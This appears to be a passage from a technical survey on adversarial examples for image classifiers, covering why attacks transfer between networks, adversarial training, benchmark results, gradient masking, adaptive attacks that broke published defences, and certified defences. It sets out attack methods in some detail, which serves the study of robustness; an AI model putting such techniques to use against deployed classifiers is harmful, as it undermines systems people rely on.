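A perturbation transfers between two networks when their gradients point in partly similar directions. Researchers have proposed two main explanations for why this happens even when the networks start from different random weights. One is that the training data contain fragile but useful patterns, which any accurate network tends to learn. The other is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, and similar data lead them to arrange those features in similar ways.

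### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. They define a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1:

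- f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive number ρ;
- f is robustly useful if the average is still at least some positive number γ after an attacker has made y·f as low as the perturbation budget allows on every input;
- f is a useful, non-robust feature if it is useful but the attacker can push the average below zero.

Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.3 for some pattern f, and an attacker can change f by 0.5 on any input. The attacker can then lower the average to −0.2, so a pattern that used to help the network now indicates the wrong class. If the attacker could change f by only 0.1, the average would stay at 0.2 or above and f would be robust.

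Ilyas and colleagues also analysed classes whose inputs form bell-shaped clouds. For example, two clouds might be centred on (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first value and 0.05 in the second. The most accurate classifier weights each value by its centre divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, but a shift of about 0.125 moves the centre of either cloud to the decision boundary. A classifier that ignores the second value is right only 84% of the time, but moving a centre to its boundary takes a shift of 1. Two classifiers trained for accuracy on separate samples of these data would both have weights close to 1 and 40, so the same small shift would fool both.

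The second value here helps to tell the classes apart, whereas in Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting, a network uses low-variance directions to fit chance patterns.

### Rebuilding images from a robust network's features

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain both kinds of feature by building a version of the CIFAR-10 training set that keeps mainly the robust ones. They first trained a network adversarially, with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each training image, they then adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same last-layer features in this network, as Springer and colleagues later did with test images, and gave it the training image's label. They trained a new network on the resulting images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the original test images.

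| Training images and method | Unaltered | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the training images gave an ordinarily trained network some robustness, so the data contribute to the weakness. But the gain is limited. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness steps. The network trained on rebuilt images classified 2.0% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

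Crawford and colleagues traced the gap to non-robust features that the new network had learned from the supposedly robust images. They attributed this to robust and non-robust features being intertwined. Springer and colleagues had earlier proposed that non-robust features usually respond to small patterns entangled with larger ones that people can recognise. If so, no dataset can fully separate the two kinds of feature, because which parts of a pattern are used still depends on the network.

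### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether fragile features alone can teach a network to classify ordinary images:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, choose a wrong label t.
3. Perturb the image by projected gradient descent, with an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, so that the network gives it the label t.
4. Save the perturbed image with t as its label.

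Nearly every image in the new dataset looks mislabeled to a person. The researchers chose t either at random or by a fixed rule that moves each label one place along the list, so cats are labeled "deer" and dogs are labeled "frog". They trained new networks on these datasets and tested them on unaltered, correctly labeled images. They also used a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals.

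| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network trained on the fixed-label images gave 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images their correct label and only 16.2% the label assigned by the fixed rule. If it had learned only what people see in the training images, it would have called a cat a deer and got almost every test image wrong. When the researchers used a robust network to make the perturbations, 5.8% of test images received their correct label and 65.5% received the rule's label. The small perturbations made for the ordinary network therefore contained enough information about the target classes to outweigh the visible content.

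The random-label result is weaker evidence because a perturbation can also add a faint trace of a robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten features known to be robust. With the random-label data, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% expected by chance. With the fixed-label data, it reached only 6.8%, so leaked robust features cannot explain the fixed-label result.

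Crawford and colleagues reproduced both findings on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%.

If transfer depends on shared fragile features, an attack should transfer best to the network designs that learn most from those features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the fixed-label images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that then did better on ordinary test images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. The trend also held for attacks that aimed at a chosen label. Five designs make a small sample, and a design that resembles ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for some other reason.

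### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples do not appear to use features of this kind. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed such examples by changing the loss that the attack minimises. Each gradient step changes the input to push the attacked network's prediction towards the wrong label and the predictions of ten other networks towards the correct one. The resulting input should fool the attacked network without changing the features that the other networks also rely on.

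Nakkiran compared this method with ordinary projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, using an L∞ budget of 8 brightness steps, then repeated the fixed-label experiment with each method. The transfer test used a newly trained network that was not among the ten.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network under attack gives the chosen label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| New network gives the chosen label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
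| After training on the altered images: correct labels on ordinary images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the altered images: shifted labels on ordinary images | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new network also learned almost nothing about the true classes from the perturbations that did not transfer. In this replication, the network learned the shifted labels better than the correct ones even with the ordinary attack, so the preference for fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues observed depends on the set-up.

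Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features to learn. Every image is all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on a scale of −1 to 1. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, which suggests that fitting the wrong labels made it vulnerable.

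In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples use predictive features, or that the data alone cause them. They pointed out that Nakkiran's examples fit the trend they had found across five network designs, since networks learned little from these examples and the examples transferred little between networks. The objection therefore refutes the broadest reading of their title but supports their explanation of transfer.

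Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks produce such "adversarial bugs", as they call them. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random weights and compared the copies' average output on an image before and after the attack. They then divided this difference by the typical difference between two real images with the old and new labels. A score near 1 means that the copies react as if the image had changed class, and a score near 0 means that the attack exploits something peculiar to one network.

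With a budget of one brightness step, 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at three steps, 15% at five and 0.2% at eight. So attacks with small budgets mostly exploited faults in a single network, while those with larger budgets changed features that the copies shared. This may help explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that enlarged perturbations transferred so much better.

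The score measures agreement among networks, so it cannot by itself prove that shared features cause transfer. Two further checks make that explanation more plausible. Crawford and colleagues applied to the altered images the same kinds of random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, but 86% of those made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label. Networks trained on the non-transferring examples also reached only 11.3% accuracy with random wrong labels and 7.8% with fixed wrong labels.

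### When features overlap inside a network

Superposition locates the weakness in a network's internal representation. Here a feature is a direction in a layer, whereas for Ilyas and colleagues it is a function of the input. Suppose the layer represents its features by directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1. If feature i has strength aᵢ, the layer holds h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and projecting h onto vⱼ gives a reading for feature j:

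vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

The sum is called interference. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a layer can have only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions.

If two features in a crowded layer have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their overlap is 0.6. An input that contains the first feature at strength 0.5 and none of the second gives h = (0.5, 0) and a reading of 0.3 for the second feature. Increasing the first feature's strength to 1 raises the reading for the second to 0.6, although the input still contains none of it.

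Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that overlap between features seldom matters on natural inputs, because few features are active at once and a network can learn to ignore small false readings. But an attacker can make these small readings add up. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move it by only about 0.05.

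Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack on a linear network with one hidden layer, h = Wₑx, where the score for label c is w_c·h. To raise the score of label k relative to label j as far as possible within an L2 budget, the attacker should choose

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

A perturbation δ changes the gap between the scores by (w_k − w_j)·Wₑδ, which equals the dot product of δ with Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j). For a fixed length of δ, this change is largest when δ points in the same direction as Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j). The most effective perturbation therefore changes each input value in proportion to the dot product of that input's direction in the hidden layer with w_k − w_j.

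They illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions, each with one input value. Classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a network where class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the three inputs in the proportions (−1, 1, 0). In a network where class 3 has the direction (1, −1)/√2, the proportions are (−1, 1, −√2). The cosine between these attacks is 0.71, so by the gradient rule each would have 71% of its full effect on the other network. Rotating all of a network's directions together doesn't change their overlaps, so the best attack stays the same.

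### Controlling the overlap

Stevinson and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task in which each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. This rule lets researchers recalculate the correct label after every attack, which they cannot do for photographs. The networks' hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes. As noted earlier, projected gradient descent on these networks matched the theoretical best attack with a cosine of at least 0.92.

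Researchers changed which inputs tended to be active together and trained networks from different random weights. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. Linking the inputs in pairs raised transfer to 33%. When classes were arranged in a circle and neighbours tended to be active together, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

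The overlap also affected whether attacks worked at all. None of 1,000 attempts succeeded when there were as many dimensions as classes. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 75.8% with four classes to 11.1% with eight.

For photographs, the researchers added a narrow layer just before the label scores of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches. An attack that changes the network's label from truck to car also affects the scores for other classes, such as horse and ship. The researchers predicted these side effects from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The two-dimensional version classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly, but poor accuracy does not explain the match,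 because a ResNet-50 with the same narrow layer reached 94.5% and the correlation was still 0.80.

However, widening the layer barely helped against attacks. With an L∞ budget of two brightness steps, the vision transformer's accuracy was 11.5% with the narrowest layer and 13.8% with the widest. Overlap between class directions shaped the attacks, but removing most of it left the network almost as easy to fool, so something else must also have made it vulnerable, perhaps including superposition in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples but not necessary.

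The transfer rates of 5% and 98% come from the artificial task. For photographs, the researchers compared the pattern of overlaps between separately trained networks and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. The researchers suggest that the networks had trouble with the same pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs, and so placed them close together. This agreement disappeared when the researchers started from a network already trained on millions of other images. That network made almost no errors on CIFAR-10, and the order of its class directions varied at random from run to run. If attacks transfer between such networks, the arrangement of classes in the last layer cannot be the reason.

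Gorton and Lewis studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features were in the training data, the more of them the network stored in superposition, and the easier it generally was to disrupt. Vulnerability dipped when pairs of features occupied opposite ends of the same direction, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of overlap. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Of the two networks they compared in detail, the non-robust one had about twice as much interference on average.

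Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so they compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. The non-robust features account could also predict this result, since a network that stops using fragile features has fewer features to store.

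They also counted active features in the network's last stage. Images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351 on average, compared with 126 for unaltered images and 128 for images altered by the fast gradient sign method. At this stage, only the stronger attack produced the large increase in active features that the theory predicts.

### Do the two explanations compete?

Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a complement to explanations based on the data. Superposition and fragile features in the data can each produce adversarial examples without the other. The classifier for the two bell-shaped clouds has no hidden layer in which features could overlap, and its weakness comes entirely from a predictive but fragile input value. In the artificial task, networks trained on the same kind of data were robust when the hidden layer was wide enough and fragile when it was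 too narrow.

Ilyas and colleagues disagree with Stevinson and colleagues about what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, it depends on the feature, the data and how large a perturbation the attacker can make. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in a network that gives it a separate direction and fragile in one where it overlaps with others. The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions about a network with more dimensions. The extra dimensions could remove a weakness caused by overlap, but they would not stop the network from using a fragile pattern that improves its accuracy.

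Both explanations trace the shared weaknesses to the data, which lead separate networks either to learn the same fragile patterns or to arrange their features in the same way. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can also account for the wrong-label experiment, because the perturbations would contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this. The best way to distinguish the two explanations would be to reduce superposition in a large image network without changing its data or training, but they report that no method for doing so is available.

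### Perturbations that sway people

If perturbations change patterns that belong to the visual world, people might respond to them too. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could often predict which label a machine would give to an adversarial image, but many of these images were collages or resembled television static rather than slightly altered photographs. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines was weak and that people often guessed from superficial cues such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers.

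In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of a photograph that differed only slightly and asked, with no time limit, which looked more like, for example, a cat. In one experiment, the photograph showed something other than a cat. One version had a perturbation that made networks more likely to answer "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right. Flipping the perturbation preserved its size but misaligned it with the picture.

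In three experiments of this general kind, each with nearly 400 participants, people tended to choose the version that the networks favoured. The average bias was about 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. It grew with the perturbation budget, which ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps. The participants had to choose between two versions of one picture, so the result does not mean that they mistook it for a cat.

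The effect is small, but it suggests that some perturbations alter patterns that both people and networks respond to. In a related experiment, where people saw the images only briefly, the researchers computed the perturbations on a group of networks, which favours shared patterns over the faults of any one network. If this interpretation is right, Nakkiran's non-transferring examples should have little or no effect on people, so they would be a useful comparison.

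Occasionally a perturbation within a standard size limit changes what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a classifier that combines several resolutions of each image. With changes of at most 8 brightness steps, a house looked like a road and a sea like a mountain, both to the classifier and to people. An adversarial example must keep its correct label, and such an image does not, so counting the new label as an error penalises the classifier for agreeing with people.

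## Which defences have held up?

Researchers have published hundreds of defended networks, and most kinds of defence failed once somebody designed an attack for them. Adversarial training has held up best, although it doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that nobody has tried. Certified defences come with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the network's answer, but usually either that size is very small or the network is much less accurate.

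### Training against an attacker

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs perturbed to fool it, as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the average runs over images x with labels y. Training alternates between two loops:

1. The inner loop holds the weights fixed and runs projected gradient descent on each image to find a perturbation with a high loss.
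2. The outer loop holds the perturbed images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them.

The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change, so it isn't obvious that the outer step makes progress. Danskin's theorem shows that it does if the loss is smooth and the inner loop finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

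If the true worst-case loss on an image were close to zero, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on that image. Adversarial training does not guarantee this, because its inner loop may miss the worst perturbation.

Adversarial training also needs a strong attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of perturbations that method produces but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The network has to be large enough too. Some small networks that could learn to classify ordinary digits gave every image the same label when trained against the stronger attack.

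The inner loop, which generates the perturbations, uses the most compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Awad and colleagues used a version that needs less compute, called free adversarial training, which processes each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbations.

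### The record on CIFAR-10

In 2017, a CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, which was limited to changes of 8 brightness steps per pixel. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, still uses that limit as its standard. It tests networks with AutoAttack, which combines two self-adjusting versions of projected gradient descent, a search for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack. The table shows some of the leaderboard's results.

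| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial, with extra unlabelled images (2019) | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial, with 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adversarial, with 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row is the current record, set by Bartoldson and colleagues. Even this network misclassifies more than a quarter of the attacked photographs.

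The second-placed entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the record-holding network. It first scored 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. An attack adapted to the added operation then reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 network first.

### How much further can scale go?

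Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, with 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. For images of perfect quality, one formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. More weights and more images shrink the first two terms, but E remains. The researchers converted this remaining loss into an accuracy limit of about 90%.

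The formulas helped at practical sizes by indicating that the previous record-holder was too large for its training budget. A network less than a third of its size reached 71.59% with the same amount of computation. Getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, to nearly a billion times the computation the record network used, and it rests on a single family of network designs.

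To find out why accuracy might level off, the team looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. The researchers judged 727 invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class, and some clearly showed a different one. If people could label all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

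Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The three raters are a small sample, and not a fully independent one because they came from the research team. Still, their answers suggest that a budget of 8 brightness steps is sometimes enough to change the correct label, which would make a perfect score on this test the wrong goal.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studied how scale affects adversarial training in language models that classify text. The goal was to reduce a strong attack's success rate to below 10%. A model ten times larger needed only about 38% as many training examples to reach that target, although each round of training took more compute. Training with a weaker attack that chose tokens at random did not reach the target at any model size, much as training with the fast gradient sign method had failed on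 images.

Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models and found that, without adversarial training, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the error measure by 13.4% on average, against 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data. The tests used random noise, masks, image corruptions and changes of style, so the results are weak evidence of robustness to perturbations optimised against a particular network.

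*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that using more computation to produce an answer can make a model much more robust, provided that training has prepared the model to use it.

### Why so many defences failed

Gradient attacks failed against defensive distillation because the gradient no longer led to the adversarial examples that existed. This problem is called gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the image. Changing a pixel from 0.44 to 0.441 leaves the rounded value at 0.4, so the gradient with respect to that pixel is zero and projected gradient descent can't use it to choose a direction. But raising the pixel to 0.46 changes the rounded value to 0.5, and an attacker can still work out which way to move it by computing the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there.

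In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified three ways a defence's design can deprive attackers of useful gradients, and found a way around each.

| What happens to the gradient | Typical cause | How the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing or wrong | Rounding or numerical errors | Run the step as usual, but use a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient |
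| It is random | Random changes to the image or network at each prediction | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| It vanishes or explodes | Repeated processing of the image, which acts like a very deep network | Search only among images that the processing leaves unchanged |

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Without the adversarial training that some of them added, four of the seven had 0% accuracy under attack, and two more had less than 10%. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not overturn the claims of Mądry and colleagues.

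Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

- one-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images;
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

Each of the five signs indicates that the gradient attack is working badly. For example, a black-box attack should never beat a white-box attack, because an attacker who knows the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack. Many researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list misses some cases of gradient masking.

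Standard tests catch many weak defences. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the designers of AutoAttack re-tested more than 50 defended models and often found robustness overstated by more than ten percentage points. To keep its standard test reliable, RobustBench accepts only defences that have usable gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop while classifying an image. Defences outside these limits often just make gradient attacks harder, according to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues in *RobustBench*. They also welcome adaptive attacks on any entry, and the leaderboard records the lowest accuracy found.

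An adaptive attack broke Ensemble Everything Everywhere on CIFAR-100, and the defence did no better on CIFAR-10 when *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* re-tested it on 100 images, with perturbations limited to 8 brightness steps. The defence makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes a prediction from several layers of the network, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer. Its designers were also encouraged that perturbations computed on the network looked like the target class, as they often do for robust networks.

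| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the predictions instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

The largest gains came from removing CrossMax during the search and from the final tuning, which required knowledge of the defence but no new attack methods.

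Attackers can make mistakes too. In the first version of this evaluation, a bug allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget. One of the defence's designers found the bug, and the evaluators now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

Evaluations of language-model defences in 2025 and 2026 found a similar pattern, with many defences failing against attackers who adapted to them.

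### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing can be evaluated without relying on testers to try a strong enough attack. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies the noisy image, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times with fresh noise, and returns the most common label.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the next most common one. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

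R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The proof works because a perturbation of length r only shifts the cloud of noisy copies by r, and the old and new clouds overlap. At worst, the shift lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by r/σ. The two become equal when r = R, so a shorter perturbation can't change which label is most common.

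Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The formula Ford and colleagues used for the distance to a linear classifier's boundary gives the same answer for this noise and a 10% error rate. A flat boundary is the worst case for smoothing, so the certificate also holds for boundaries of any other shape.

In practice, p_A, the probability that a noisy copy of the image gets the most likely label, can only be estimated from samples, which limits the certified radius. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.993. At a noise level of σ = 0.5, that certifies a radius of about 1.23, however easy the image is to classify. More noise would allow a larger radius but makes the image harder to classify.

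Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under any perturbation within a given radius. For ImageNet photographs and a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% in 2019. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the added noise before classification.

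This radius is small for a large image. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, shifts each colour value by only a third of a brightness step. Even on a CIFAR-10 photograph, the radius of 0.64 in the example amounts to about 3 steps per value, so it does not cover the L∞ budget of 8 steps used on RobustBench.

Other methods can certify that L∞ budget directly, by bounding how far the network's scores can move. One such network on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24%, and AutoAttack could not reduce its accuracy below 32.64%. The certified figure therefore accounts for nearly all of the network's robustness, but its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%.

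A certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same, so the label may still be wrong. It does not cover larger changes, including many patches, rotations and shifts. It also doesn't rule out that a perturbation within the radius has changed what the image shows. With randomised smoothing, there is a small chance that the sampling has overestimated p_A and the certificate is wrong.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

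The two bell-shaped clouds used earlier to explain fragile features show how accuracy and robustness can conflict. One classifier uses both input values, and the other ignores the second, fragile one. If an attacker may change each value by 0.2, the share of correct answers is:

| Classifier | Unaltered inputs | Attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both values | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| Ignores the fragile value | 84.1% | 78.8% |

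No amount of training data would remove the conflict in this example, because the fragile value carries real information about the class.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the trade-off for 186 robust networks listed on RobustBench by comparing each with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design. The last column includes only the networks with an exact match.

| Images and budget | Average accuracy of robust networks on unaltered images | Points lost, all matches | Points lost, exact matches |
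|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8 steps | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8 steps | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4 steps | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

These figures may understate how much making a network robust reduces its accuracy on unaltered images, because many of the robust networks were trained on millions of extra images. The record CIFAR-10 network is only about one point less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary network on the leaderboard, but it is also much larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images.

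Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling changes that weren't designed to mislead it. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three robust ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, adversarial training helped on average across many kinds of corruption.

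The main argument against an unavoidable trade-off is that people are both accurate and hard to fool, so photographs must contain enough robust information to classify them well. Progress on RobustBench supports this view. The 2024 record-holder is 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the network of Mądry and colleagues on unaltered images, and almost 30 points more accurate under attack. Much of the measured loss of accuracy may therefore come from limited data, small networks and imperfect training. Some may also come from the size of perturbation allowed, since Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that attacks used in training can produce invalid images, which would teach a network wrong labels.

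Several groups have tried to reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images that adversarial training causes. *Robust Alignment* (2026) changes the training method and reports a better average of ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 than nine related methods. Another approach combines the predictions of an ordinary network and a robust one. MixedNUTS, the combination with the highest accuracy under attack on RobustBench, correctly classifies 95.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% of attacked ones. Its accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the record network's on unaltered images and 4 points lower on attacked ones.

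### One attack against a family of defences

Keeping the exact defence secret, or switching between several at random, protects a system only if the defences have different weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) that defences of the same type often have the same weaknesses.

Wang and colleagues first studied purifiers, which try to clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. The eight they tested included blurring filters, JPEG compression and diffusion models. A standard attack computed on the classifier alone succeeded against them 16% of the time on average. The researchers then computed perturbations through one simple diffusion purifier, averaging the gradient over its random noise, and tried the images on the other eight. With a budget of 4 brightness steps, these attacks succeeded between 58% and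 96% of the time. The published average of 80.4% includes the classifier with no purifier. The average for the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%.

The attacker in these tests knew the classifier's weights, and every purifier fed the same classifier, which made transfer easier. The shared classifier cannot fully explain the transfer, because perturbations computed through a simple blurring filter and the same classifier fooled four of the five diffusion purifiers only 7% to 13% of the time.

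Perturbations transferred much less between adversarially trained classifiers. At the same budget, perturbations computed on one of four such networks fooled the others 5.8% of the time on average, while direct attacks on each network succeeded about 30% of the time. Awad and colleagues had reported much stronger transfer between robust networks, but they used a budget of 16 steps. Wang and colleagues argue that such a large budget can damage the image enough to mislead many networks, even if they share no weakness.

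The proportions were higher in systems that answer questions about images. Wang and colleagues kept the language model fixed and swapped the network that processes the image. Perturbations made for one robust image network, FARE, caused errors with another, SimCLIP, 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack. Perturbations made for the ordinary image network caused almost no errors with the robust ones.

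Randomly switching between such closely related defences would therefore add little protection. Wang and colleagues suggest training defences to have different weaknesses. They did not test whether attacks that fool purifiers also fool adversarially trained networks, so a mixture of the two might still be harder to fool than either family alone.

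## How do perturbed observations mislead an agent that acts?

When a perturbed observation makes an agent choose a wrong action, the effect goes beyond a classifier's wrong label because the action changes the agent's environment and what it observes next. One perturbation can therefore keep causing harm after the attacker has stopped.

### The true state and the observed state

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′).

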